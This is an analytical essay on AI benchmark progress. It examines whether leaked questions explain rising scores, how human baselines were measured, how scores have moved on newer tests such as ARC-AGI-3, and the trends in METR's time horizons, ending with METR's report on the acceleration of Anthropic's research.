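The private share rose from 45% to 60%, entirely because of FrontierCode 2.0, a test on which the open-weight models did comparatively well. IT之家 reports 28% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and 25.5% for Kimi K3.1 Pro, against 25.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 25.2% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, though Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest score. The article found the most striking gaps on two public tests. Kimi scored 37% on HLE-Diamond, against 68% for Claude Opus 5.5, and 34% on Terminal-Bench-Science, against 63% for GPT-6 Astra. At these tests' weights, gaps of that size would contribute about seven points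 to the index, more than half of the 12-point difference. If leaked questions had been raising the open-weight models' scores, the biggest gaps should have been on the private tests.

Harder tests are a more likely explanation, because they can widen a gap without any leaks. On the logistic curve from Epoch AI's method, two models that score 95% and 85% on an easy test might score 50% and 23% on a harder one. The gap nearly triples although neither model has changed. Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) already showed this pattern in April 2026. The best open-weight models were 6 points behind GPT-5.5 on the overall index, but 15 points behind on both CritPt, whose answers are hidden, and Terminal-Bench Hard, whose tasks are public.

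Differences within a single model grew too. Users can set how much effort Claude Sonnet 5.5 puts into an answer, and IT之家 reports that the spread between its settings grew from 20 points on version 4.3 to 29 on version 5. This nine-point increase is the same as for the gap between open and closed models, so the new version separates results more widely even when the training data are the same, as they are at every setting. This isn't conclusive, because reciting a memorised answer takes little effort, so removing leaked questions could also widen the spread.

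A separate set of private coding tasks also gives little sign that open-weight models depend on leaked questions. On the *Code Index* from Revelo, a company that sells training data, the open-weight DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scores 38.9 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scores 39.4. The two models ran in different harnesses, so they may be less evenly matched than the scores suggest.

### How much of the rise leaks could explain

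The next table uses the formula for leaks to calculate the share of answers a model would have had to memorise to produce a false result, for the scores that first passed the human baselines. One column gives the share at which the score without leaks would equal the human baseline, and the other gives the share at which it would equal the frontier score at launch.

| Benchmark and model | Score | Share memorised if the model only matched people | Share memorised if there was no progress since launch |
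|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, Gemini Ultra | 90.0% | 2% | 82% |
| MMLU, o1-preview | 92.3% | 25% | 86% |
| MATH, o1 | 94.8% | 48% | 94% |
| GPQA Diamond, o3 | 87.7% | 35% | 80% |
| ARC-AGI-1, o3 | 75.7% | 32% | 70% |
| MMMU, GPT-5.1 | 83.2% | 3% | 59% |

Leaks could explain the whole rise only if the models had memorised most of every test, including 94% of MATH. These shares would be somewhat smaller (88% for MATH) if the leaked questions were the ones a model would otherwise have failed. A leak of that size is possible for a public test with published solutions, but results on the fresh copy of GSM8K showed nothing like it in frontier models. Such a leak is also unlikely for ARC-AGI-1, because ARC Prize kept the test tasks off the public web.

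The dates when AI passed people are less secure. Gemini Ultra's lead on MMLU and GPT-5.1's on MMMU would disappear if the models had memorised 2% or 3% of the answers. Subtracting the 6.2-point advantage suggested by the SWE-bench Verified audit from the other four scores would leave o3 above the human baselines on GPQA Diamond and ARC-AGI-1, but put o1-preview below the baseline on MMLU and o1 below it on MATH. Later models scored higher on both, so AI would probably still have passed people on those two benchmarks, but at a later date.

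Faulty questions make the rise from near zero look smaller if they reject correct answers, as most of the faulty questions on SWE-bench Verified did. They can also make AI seem to overtake people sooner, if the people answered the same questions without having seen the answer key.

Training for the test could explain much more of the rise than leaks could, because a model can learn to answer every question of a given kind without seeing any of them beforehand. The gain would then be real for that kind of question, and would also appear on a newly written version of the test or a private set of questions in the same format. Neither would show whether the model could do a different kind of task that its developer had not prepared it for.

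## What "human-level" means on these tests

The human baselines on these tests come from different groups of people. The usual baseline for MMLU is an estimate for experts who never took the test. The baseline for MATH is one exceptional student's score, and the one for OSWorld is the score of students using software they didn't know.

| Benchmark | Human score | People behind the score | Kind of figure |
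|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 89.8% | strong candidates in real exams | estimate |
| MMLU | 34.5% | crowd workers without special training | average |
| MATH | 90% | a three-time maths olympiad gold medallist | best of six people |
| GPQA Diamond | 81.2% | people with, or studying for, a PhD in the subject | average |
| GPQA Diamond | 69.7% | PhD-level experts whom OpenAI recruited | average |
| GPQA Diamond | 21.9% | people with, or studying for, a PhD in another subject | average |
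| ARC-AGI-2 | 60% | about 400 members of the public | average |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 100% | the same people, with at least two solving each task | panel |
| OSWorld | 72.4% | computer science students new to the software | average |

The descriptions for GPQA Diamond and OSWorld come from a list of human scores by the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, a research group.

### How testers arrived at the scores

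Hendrycks and colleagues based MMLU's expert figure of 89.8% on how 95th-percentile candidates score in the exams that supplied the questions. On the American medical licensing exam, for instance, such a candidate gets about 87%. Nobody is that good in all 57 subjects, so the figure is roughly what a group with a different specialist for each subject would score. In some subjects the "expert" is a strong high-school student, because the questions imitate high-school exams.

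The six students who tried MATH got 8, 13, 14, 15, 18 and 18 of the 20 problems right, an average of 72%. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, the medallist whose score set the 90% baseline missed two problems because of small arithmetic errors, and an expert with enough time could in theory score 100%. Twenty problems are also too few for a precise estimate, since someone who gets 18 right could plausibly have a true success rate anywhere from 70% to 97%. That range includes the 94.8% that OpenAI's o1 scored when it passed the baseline.

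Two groups of experts scored 11.5 points apart on GPQA Diamond, and OpenAI's o1 scored between them, at 77.3%. If the lower expert score is the baseline, AI had passed experts by the end of 2024, even without the disputed o3 result. Specialists from other fields scored 21.9%, below the 25% expected from guessing, so even very able people can do no better than chance on this test outside their own subject. Scores below chance can occur when the wrong options look convincing to outsiders, or when the designers favour questions that outsiders got wrong.

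OSWorld's testers didn't know the programs they had to use, so people who work with them every day would probably score above 72.4%. *OSUniverse* (2025), a paper introducing a rival test, criticizes OSWorld as unfair to models because some of its instructions are vague. A person could ask what they meant or look up the steps, but the model can do neither. These problems matter less now that agents have a larger lead over people. *Desktop-Delta Bench* (2026) reports that agents had passed 85% on OSWorld-Verified by July 2026. This is much better evidence than GPT-5.4's unconfirmed 75.0% that agents have passed the human score, though that score comes from the original version of the tasks.

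ARC-AGI-2, the 2025 successor to the ARC grid puzzles, has the most carefully measured human baseline of the five. According to *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), 407 people worked on candidate puzzles in a conference room. They received $115–150 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each task they solved. They succeeded in 62% of 13,405 attempts, but that figure includes many puzzles that were left out of the final test. Epoch AI gives their average on the evaluation tasks as 60%.

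The median attempt took 2.3 minutes. The bonus may have encouraged people to abandon hard puzzles for easier ones, so they might have scored higher with unlimited time. ARC Prize found no clear relationship between people's scores and their self-reported backgrounds. Expertise therefore seems to matter far less here than on GPQA Diamond, though the participants had all volunteered for a paid session of puzzles.

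### Averages, panels and crossing dates

People's scores on ARC-AGI-2 also circulate as 100%, because ARC Prize kept a task only if at least two people had solved it in no more than two attempts. About nine or ten people tried each task. Suppose ten people each have a 60% chance of solving a puzzle, independently of one another. The probability that at least two succeed is

1 − 0.4¹⁰ − 10 × 0.6 × 0.4⁹ = 99.8%

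A group of people who each fail four puzzles in ten can together solve almost all of them. Real puzzles vary in difficulty, which lowers the share a group can solve, but the designers then discarded any puzzle that fewer than two people solved. The 100% figure shows that every remaining task is within human reach, but it isn't any individual's score.

A panel score for people is like a model's pass@k score, which allows several attempts. A model scored on its first one or two attempts therefore looks worse against a panel than against one person.

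The choice also affects when AI reaches "human level". If ARC-AGI-2 has the same slope as ARC-AGI-1 on Epoch AI's index, and the frontier advances by 14 points a year, a model's score would take about 14 months to rise from 60%, the average test-taker's level, to 98%, close to the panel's. On three older tests, the actual dates are even further apart.

| Benchmark | Human score | When the frontier reached it |
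|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 34.5% (crowd workers) | at launch, in 2020 |
| MMLU | 89.8% (estimate for experts) | December 2023 or September 2024 |
| MATH | 40% (weakest of six students) | June 2022 |
| MATH | 90% (best of six students) | December 2024 |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 64.2% (average of online participants) | December 2024 |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 98% (panel) | 2026 |

A third human figure for ARC-AGI-1 comes from the private tasks that ARC Prize uses to judge its contest. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two people tried these tasks and scored 97% and 98%. Both scored far above the online average, but two testers are too few to represent people in general.

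Scores rose regardless of these choices, but the choices affect whether AI took two years or four to reach human level. A writer who wants an early or a late date can usually find a real human score to support it.

### The missing score for Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of very difficult questions written by specialists in many fields. Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* says human experts score about 90% on it, but no published measurement appears to support that figure. Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam (Preview)* (2025) describes 2,700 questions across dozens of subjects, from world-class mathematics to the humanities, and no single expert could answer most of them. A score of 90% could at best describe a panel of specialists who each answer questions from their own field, and it would mean little without knowing how many specialists there were and under what conditions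 they worked.

The exam's makers do use the word "expert", but to describe how advanced the questions are. Scale AI writes that high accuracy would demonstrate expert-level performance on closed-ended scientific questions. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), the *Nature* paper by the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the question writers, describes the exam as being at the frontier of human knowledge. A model that scored 90% would know a great deal, but it could not be said to have outperformed any particular group of people.

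### What testers should disclose

Wei and colleagues (not the Wei who wrote *Successful language model evals*) studied human baselines in general in a 2025 paper for the machine-learning conference ICML. According to the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's summary, they concluded that existing baselines are not rigorous or well documented enough to support firm comparisons between people and AI. They also proposed a checklist for better baselines.

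*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological knowledge, shows what such a list can contain. Testers should state how many people took part, their qualifications and how the testers recruited them. They should describe the resources people could use and any differences between the human test and the AI test. If they compare a model's average with something other than a human average, they should say why. A developer with no human score should explain why.

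MMLU's expert estimate would not meet most of these requirements, because it has no participants. MATH's baseline is small but openly described, including each student's attitude to mathematics.

Developers' own reports are also incomplete. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three frontier developers' reports from spring 2025 with the standard. All three included several of the recommended details, but many details appeared inconsistently and a few appeared in none of the reports. The comparison covered the whole standard, not only human baselines, and was limited to one field of testing.

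### Equal scores with different mistakes

Even with a perfectly measured baseline, the comparison is only between averages. Suppose a person and a model each answer 80 of 100 questions correctly. The person misses the 20 hardest, while the model misses ten of those and ten that almost everyone finds easy. An employer could rely on the person for the easy work, but not on the model.

People's abilities usually come in a predictable order. As the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab points out, someone who can solve a PhD-level chemistry problem can almost certainly also answer a common-sense question about time or space. AI models often break this order. People who write exams for humans assume the order holds and leave out the easy questions, so their exams can't show whether a model would get those questions wrong.

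*CogGym* (2026) measured how closely models' answers follow people's in experiments on human thinking. It used R², which here is the share of item-to-item variation in people's answers that another set of answers accounts for. For comparison, it split the human participants into halves and checked how well one half's answers predicted the other's.

| Type of material | People compared with people | Best model compared with people |
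|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.93 | 0.60 (Grok 4.3) |
| Images | 0.95 | 0.53 (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
| Video | 0.92 | 0.23 (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |

These results cover 179 experiments, each with an average of at least ten human responses per item. People agreed closely with one another, while even the best models often responded differently from them, most of all to video. This is evidence that models and people approach such tasks differently, but not that the models do worse, because a model that avoided a common human error would also have a lower R².

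### Humanity's First Exam

A model can also answer a question correctly and then fail when someone rewords it or asks it again. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a technical report from Google, measures how often this happens on elementary tasks. The test has 544 prompts in 136 families, each with four closely related versions of one question. One prompt shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many at the front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign (also printed in Google's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon*).

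The usual score, pass@1, is the share of single attempts that succeed. The five best models scored 96% to 98%, and they solved every family at least once. A much stricter score requires a model to be right consistently, across repeated attempts and across the related versions in a family. On that score, the five models averaged 85.8%, and the best reached 92.4%. Among 12 representative models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, including smaller and faster ones, the lowest score was 18.6%.

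Chance explains part of the drop. If a model has a 97% chance of being right each time and its errors are independent, it gets four answers in a row right only 0.97⁴, or 89%, of the time. The strict score therefore shows how much less dependable the models are than a pass@1 of 97% suggests, but not that they have strange blind spots. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and letting the models reason for longer helped less there than on text.

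A person who counts coffee mugs correctly 97% of the time would also have only about an 89% chance of getting four independent counts all right. Kelly and colleagues chose tasks that they thought a majority of people could complete, and wrote that one would expect perfect consistency on them. Those are design criteria, and the headline results include no human consistency score, so whether 92.4% is above or below human level is an open question, though most readers will assume it is below.

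Kelly and colleagues also chose the questions in a way that works against the models. They included a question only if at least one of five models available in spring 2026 got it wrong at least once in four tries. They did not also look for simple questions on which people slip, such as adding a long column of figures without losing their place. A test of those would make people look unreliable. The models' weakness on these questions may not last, because Google says frontier models made significant progress on the test in the six months before its release.

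### Human groups on the capability scale

Combining many baselines avoids relying on a single one. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab did this using the method of Ho and colleagues, which gives each model one capability value based on its scores on many benchmarks. The lab entered groups of people as if they were models. GPT-5 has a value of 2.81 on this scale.

| Group | Estimated capability | When frontier models passed it |
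|---|---|---|
| Average humans | 0.55 | late 2022 |
| Skilled generalists | 1.54 | early 2024 |
| Domain experts | 2.54 | 2025 |
| Committees of domain experts | 2.97 | not yet, but close (as of 2026) |
| Top performers | 4.53 | forecast for October 2027 |

The order looks sensible, but most groups have only two to four scores. The value for top performers depends on two, the best player's 90% on GeoBench and the olympiad medallist's 90% on MATH. The medallist's score is used as a score on the hardest level of MATH, but the 20 problems came from all levels, so it is probably too high for that level. The skilled generalists' score on the same test comes from one student who disliked mathematics. The committee's 35% on FrontierMath is the share of problems that at least one of several teams, 40 people in all, solved in four and a half hours with internet access.

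The forecast is also sensitive to the assumed rate of progress. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab gives a 95% interval of May 2027 to March 2028, which reflects uncertainty about the trend in AI more than uncertainty about where the top performers belong on the scale. At Ho and colleagues' long-run rate of 0.55 units a year, models would take about three years from GPT-5 to reach 4.53, arriving in autumn 2028, after the interval ends.

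When all 38 benchmarks were included, average humans ranked above both skilled generalists and domain experts. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab had to leave out eight benchmarks, including ARC-AGI-1 and several tests of common sense, to get a sensible ranking.

The method infers a test's difficulty from how badly AI models do on it. Suppose a model with a capability of 2 scores 10% on a set of puzzles and 60% on a science exam, both with a slope of 1. By the formula, the puzzles have a difficulty of 2 + ln 9, or 4.2, and the exam 2 − ln 1.5, or 1.6. If a group of ordinary people scores 80% on the puzzles and 20% on the exam, their capability is 4.2 + ln 4, or 5.6, based on the puzzles, but 1.6 − ln 4, or 0.2, based on the exam. No single number can describe them, because the exam is harder than the puzzles for them, unlike for the model.

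Missing scores make this worse. Researchers have mostly tested ordinary people on common sense and experts on science. If the people in the example had taken only the puzzles, the method would have placed them at 5.6, far above the model. When the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab filled some of the gaps with estimated scores, most of the expert groups moved back above average humans, but average humans were still rated too high.

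Better data would therefore fix part of the problem, but accounting for the reversal in difficulty requires more than one scale, which the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab considers the natural next step. The people in the example could then be rated 5.6 for puzzles and 0.2 for science, and a model could overtake them on one scale years before the other.

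## Whether the pattern held on tests introduced since 2025

By January 2025 the rapid gains on benchmarks were well known. Karnofsky (2025) wrote in *AI Has Been Surprising for Years* that AI had matched human performance on many recent tests much faster than expected, and that creating a durable benchmark now appeared difficult. People who built later tests knew this, and several tried to make theirs last longer. These tests are a fairer check on the forecast than MMLU or MATH, because nobody could have chosen them for gains that had not yet happened.

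### Scores since launch

Humanity's Last Exam, a set of specialist questions from dozens of fields, came out in January 2025. ARC-AGI-2, a harder set of grid puzzles than the original ARC-AGI, followed that spring. Epoch AI's FrontierMath is slightly older, but most of the progress on it came after 2024, and Epoch AI added its hardest part, Tier 4, in July 2025. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the grid puzzles with small interactive games whose rules and goals the player has to discover.

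| Benchmark | Early frontier score | Later frontier score | Time between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | about 5% (January 2025) | about 25% (October 2025) | 9 months |
| FrontierMath | about 10% (January 2025) | about 25% (October 2025) | 9 months |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 3.0% (May 2025) | 84.6% (February 2026) | 9 months |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | about 5% (July 2025) | 97.6% (September 2026, corrected set) | 14 months |
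| ARC-AGI-3 | 0.5% (March 2026) | 62.7% (September 2026) | 5 months |

The scores in the first two rows come from *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, an article by Bengio, Clare and Prunkl about an update to the International AI Safety Report. Since then, Claude Opus 5.5 has scored 68% on HLE-Diamond, the version of Humanity's Last Exam that Artificial Analysis now uses, and Todd dates FrontierMath's saturation to September 2026.

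ARC-AGI-2 is the only one of the five tests with a carefully measured human average. AI passed that average, 60%, within nine months of scoring 3.0%. That was faster than on any of the older tests, except ARC-AGI-1 by the most generous count. For the other four, the table shows how quickly scores rose, but not when AI reached human-level performance.

The rise on ARC-AGI-2 was also faster than Epoch AI's formula implies. If the test had the same slope as ARC-AGI-1 and the frontier advanced by 14 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), going from 3.0% to 84.6% would take about 21 months. Perhaps the new puzzles vary less in difficulty, which would make the slope steeper. Developers may also have trained their models on similar puzzles, or used more computation on each answer. The two scores alone are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

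Early scores on the other tests were only sometimes a good guide to later ones. On FrontierMath, the score rose from 10% to 25% in nine months, which tripled the odds of solving a problem from 1:9 to 1:3. If the odds had kept tripling every nine months, as they would on a logistic curve with steady progress, the score would have reached 90% (odds of 9:1) in January 2028. It reached 90% more than a year earlier, partly because Epoch AI corrected many faulty problems in the meantime.

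The same calculation works much better for Humanity's Last Exam. The odds rose from 1:19 to 1:3, a factor of 6.3, and another nine months at that pace would have brought the score to 68% in July 2026. Claude Opus 5.5 came out in September, so progress on this test was slightly behind its early trend. But the agreement is rough, because HLE-Diamond may be harder or easier than the original exam.

Tier 4 has the most dramatic rise, but its two scores are for different sets of problems. The original set had 50 problems, 19 of them with errors, and the corrected version has 43. Even if all 19 were impossible to get right, a score of 5% on the original would equal about 8% on the sound problems, so the corrections can explain only a few points of the rise. GPT-6 Astra later solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch AI declared Tier 4 saturated.

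### GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3

On 3 September 2026 ARC Prize published two scores for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, which it had run in two harnesses. The model scored 62.7% in the Standard harness, which works the same way for every company's models, and 99.9% in the Provider Adapter harness, which uses context-management features that OpenAI designed.

Context management matters in a long game because a model can process only a limited amount of text at once. Each move adds to the record of what the model has seen and tried, and eventually the software has to drop or shorten part of it. A model that loses its note about what a switch does may have to discover the rule again. Better software can prevent such failures without changing the model.

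ARC Prize treats 62.7% as the like-for-like score, so it is the one to compare with the 30.16% that Claude Opus 5 scored in July and the 0.5% that Claude Opus 4.6 scored around the launch. Comparing 0.5% with 99.9% would combine the effects of five months of model improvements and a software change made on a single day. The 99.9% still shows customers who can use OpenAI's features what the model and that software can do together. It also shows that the remaining failures in the Standard harness did not reflect a firm limit on the model.

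Even going by the lower score, results rose more than 60 points in just over five months, on a test that ARC Prize designed after AI systems had beaten two earlier versions.

### Tests that moved slowly

Progress was much slower on some long practical tasks. One is the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a language model as quickly as possible. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, volunteers had cut the training time from about 45 minutes in May 2024 to under two minutes, in 82 recorded steps. METR gave six AI models the already highly optimised program from March 2026 and let each spend up to $10,000 per run. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were random noise. GPT-5.5 made training about 1% faster, and Claude Opus 4.8 made it about 1.5% faster.

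METR estimates that people need roughly 16 hours, or about $2,500, for each 1% gain. At that rate, $10,000 would buy a gain of about 4%, well above what the best model achieved. METR expresses the result as an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an AI model and people would achieve the same improvement. The model is cheaper than people only below that budget. The six horizons ranged from zero to $3,300.

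The human cost is very uncertain, since METR based it on interviews with two contributors and a language model's estimates. The newer models at least produced something where the older ones had produced nothing. But models may never suddenly max out a speedrun as they can an exam, because a speedrun has no answer key and no top score. Every improvement makes the next one harder to find, so a model has to keep getting better just to gain another 1%.

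METR's capability update of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), describes a different weakness in the models. METR had added longer and more open-ended tasks to its tests. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review. In another, models scored philosophical arguments worse than people did.

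These results support the view that gains are smaller on tasks where answers can't be checked automatically. But they are first measurements, like the 12% on GDPx, the simulated-workplace test. Only repeated tests can show whether models' judgement improves more slowly than their coding.

Perception also remains uneven. Most errors on Google's elementary questions were visual, and the best model's responses to videos differed widely from people's. All the fast-rising tests in the table run on a computer, so they provide no evidence that a robot will soon be able to clear any kitchen table. Robots have to cope with slippery objects, worn parts and people walking past.

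### Forecasts made beforehand

In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, paid professional forecasters to predict benchmark scores for June 2022, and their predictions provide a check on hindsight. They badly underestimated progress on MATH, where scores were about to rise quickly. They expected 12.7%, and the actual score was 50.3%. On MMLU they expected 57.1%, and the actual score was 67.5%. They were not too pessimistic about everything, since progress was slightly slower than they forecast on a test of recognising images that an attacker had altered to fool the system.

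The Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger tournament in 2022. It later checked the forecasts on four AI questions, which covered scores on MATH, MMLU and a reading test, and whether an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record on other questions, had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and AI experts had given them 24.6%. AI systems reached olympiad gold in July 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. The institute wrote in 2026 that the median expert on its current panel also appeared to be substantially underestimating progress.

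These are only a few questions, and they overlap because a forecaster who underestimated language models in general would have been wrong on all of them. Still, the errors are large and mostly in one direction, and Todd's forecast for FrontierMath later went wrong in the same way.

People who expected very rapid progress made mistakes too. *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in 2025, had AI research accelerating sharply over the next two years. In the forum thread *tdko's Shortform* (2025), one commenter pointed out that the scenario required 85% on SWE-bench by the end of that month, whereas the best score was 75%. It had been about 64% when the scenario came out, so systems had made about half of the predicted gain. (OpenAI's later audit suggests that faulty tests capped the honest score at about 84%, in which case the forecast was for a score that no system could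 properly earn.)

Another commenter in the thread compared the scenario with METR's 80% time horizon. A curve on the scenario's chart reached four hours at the end of 2025, but GPT-5 was at 25 minutes that summer. The commenter could not see how any model would be eight times better by the end of the year. No model was, but Claude Mythos Preview reached about four hours in early 2026, according to Naam, so the scenario's date was off by only a few months.

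The forum post *METR time horizons now 10x/year* estimated that horizons were growing tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024, and predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. That prediction has not come true so far. The post argued that developers had been rapidly increasing the share of their computing power spent on reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes, and that they couldn't keep multiplying this share once it was large.

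Citing coverage in The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the doubling time was still about 3.6 months in November 2026, which is equivalent to tenfold growth a year. The slowdown could still come in 2027.

### The pace on the two general scales

Epoch AI and METR each have a scale that would show a change of pace even as individual tests saturate. Ho and colleagues found that frontier capability began rising about twice as fast in April 2024. In a later analysis, Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of capability, and attributed the acceleration to reasoning models. It checked the result by preparing the data in several ways, such as including only record-setting models or only the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

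It is harder to tell whether the pace has changed again since then. Epoch AI's long-run estimate is 14 ECI points a year since September 2024, but its values for GPT-5 (150, in August 2025) and GPT-6 Astra (167, in September 2026) imply about 16 points a year, close to the 16.4 that OpenAI found on its own version of the index. On METR's scale, a doubling of the time horizon every 3.6 months corresponds to almost 17 ECI points a year, by Epoch AI's rule of thumb of five points per doubling.

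All three figures are slightly above 14, but two of them depend on the choice of starting model or on a rule of thumb. At most they suggest that public models have recently improved a little faster, not that the pace has doubled again. Marcus made a similar point in May 2026 about Claude Mythos Preview, whose time horizon had alarmed many people. On the ECI, a broader measure, the model was not far above the trend.

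METR's time-horizon estimates for individual models are too imprecise to settle the question. Its February 2026 estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was twice its estimate for GPT-5.2, released two months earlier. Lee wrote at the time that nobody could tell whether this acceleration was real or a statistical artefact. The range for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, which is nearly four doublings, or more than a year of progress at the usual rate.

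METR has twice added tasks to deal with this problem. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), published in January, it used more long tasks to re-estimate the horizons of 14 of its 33 models, and the new estimates were generally within the old margins of error. It estimated that horizons had doubled every 89 days since 2024, though a correction in March lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. The November update added tasks that would take people far longer.

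Faisal's article reports that GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take people about a working week. If that means 40 hours, it is 2.5 times the 16-hour horizon of Claude Mythos Preview, released five months earlier, and implies a doubling every 3.8 months. The closeness to the 3.6-month doubling time is reassuring, but the two figures are not independent because both come from METR's measurements. The comparison also depends on estimated completion times, because few people can spend weeks on a task for a test.

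*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) examined how errors in the human completion times could affect METR's results. METR treats the average time of the people who succeeded as exact. The reanalysis instead allowed for failed attempts, the small number of people per task, and tasks that nobody completed, for which METR had to estimate the time. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons themselves were much less certain. Counting failed attempts made them 28% to 47% longer, and an error as large as the usual difference between two people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

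At METR's current pace, a factor of 2.3 is a little over four months of progress. The growth rate could also be wrong if METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people. Those tasks would then look shorter than they are for an ordinary professional, and real growth would be faster than METR's chart shows. ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check this. ErnestScribbler also says that AI wrote nearly all the code for the reanalysis, so the reanalysis deserves an independent check.

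### METR's report on Anthropic

The strongest claim of a recent acceleration concerns one company, Anthropic. METR spent 11 weeks, from August to October 2026, examining the company's internal data, and published its findings on 5 November. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. METR's researchers would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate, according to long extracts quoted by the blogger Zvi.

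The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the ECI, which includes internal benchmarks. On that index, Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR described this in an AP report as Anthropic making as much progress on benchmarks in one year as in the previous two.

Estimates of this kind depend on where the analyst puts the break in the trend. When Anthropic first measured Claude Mythos Preview in the spring, placing the break at Claude Opus 4.5 gave a rise from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, or 1.9-fold. Placing it one model later, at Claude Opus 4.6, gave a rise from 15.7 to 67.4, or 4.3-fold, because the slope after the break then covered only two months. METR had about half a year of additional data, including scores for three internal models stronger than any the public had seen, according to Rodriguez's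 *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build better AI). METR's estimate is therefore much more reliable than the spring figures.

Anthropic's rate of improvement can double while progress at the public frontier stays nearly steady, partly because a company that is catching up improves faster than the frontier. Suppose the best model in the world goes from 150 to 165 in a year, while one company's best model goes from 143 to 165. If that company used to gain 15 points a year, its gain of 22 means it is now improving about 1.5 times as fast, although the frontier has kept its old pace. Naam thinks much of Anthropic's acceleration in the public record came from catching up.

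Zvi concedes that, judging by public models alone, Mythos could be a single jump in an otherwise unchanged trend, but says the internal models don't fit that account. Anthropic had reported a 1.7-fold acceleration with Claude Haiku 5.5, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models. If companies now hold back stronger models for longer than they used to, public scores will understate how fast AI is improving.

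METR lists reasons its estimate could be too high. The index covers tasks that a program or a language model can mark, and progress on messier work may have been slower. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, or Anthropic may have understated it, and either would make the recent rate look more impressive. Even so, Zvi reports that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher who studies AI timelines, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

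### What caused the acceleration at Anthropic

METR attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, but calls this estimate very uncertain. If it is right, AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast, since 80% of a 90% increase is 72%. METR is confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause. Rodriguez adds that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but could not explain why it lasted.

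Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning behind the 80%. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from the report, which runs to about 100 pages, and it removed the majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the cuts in a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, but he accepted that the cuts make METR's work harder to check. METR acknowledges that readers have to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal.

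The evidence that became public is weaker. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast, but METR considered those answers very weak evidence. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers produced eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026, but says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Even if staff did complete individual tasks 12 times as fast, the company as a whole would not work 12 times as fast, because experiments still take time to run.

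The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano offer a competing explanation, which is that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to account for much of the acceleration. In Naam's account of their analysis, it remains unclear how much came from AI. This doesn't directly contradict METR, which ruled out only the computation used to train models, because a company can also spend more on staff, data and computing power for experiments. For example, if the speed of progress rose with the square root of total research spending, a company that quadrupled its spending would progress twice as fast without any help from AI.

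The two explanations are also hard to separate because paying for AI agents is a form of research spending. OpenAI reports that its median researcher used agents worth $2,400 a day at list prices in October 2026, 62% more than in September. If Anthropic's spending on agents grew similarly, an economist could count the money as a larger input, while METR could count the same work as AI accelerating research. Measuring the agents' contribution would require knowing what Anthropic would have achieved by spending the same money on people and experiments instead.
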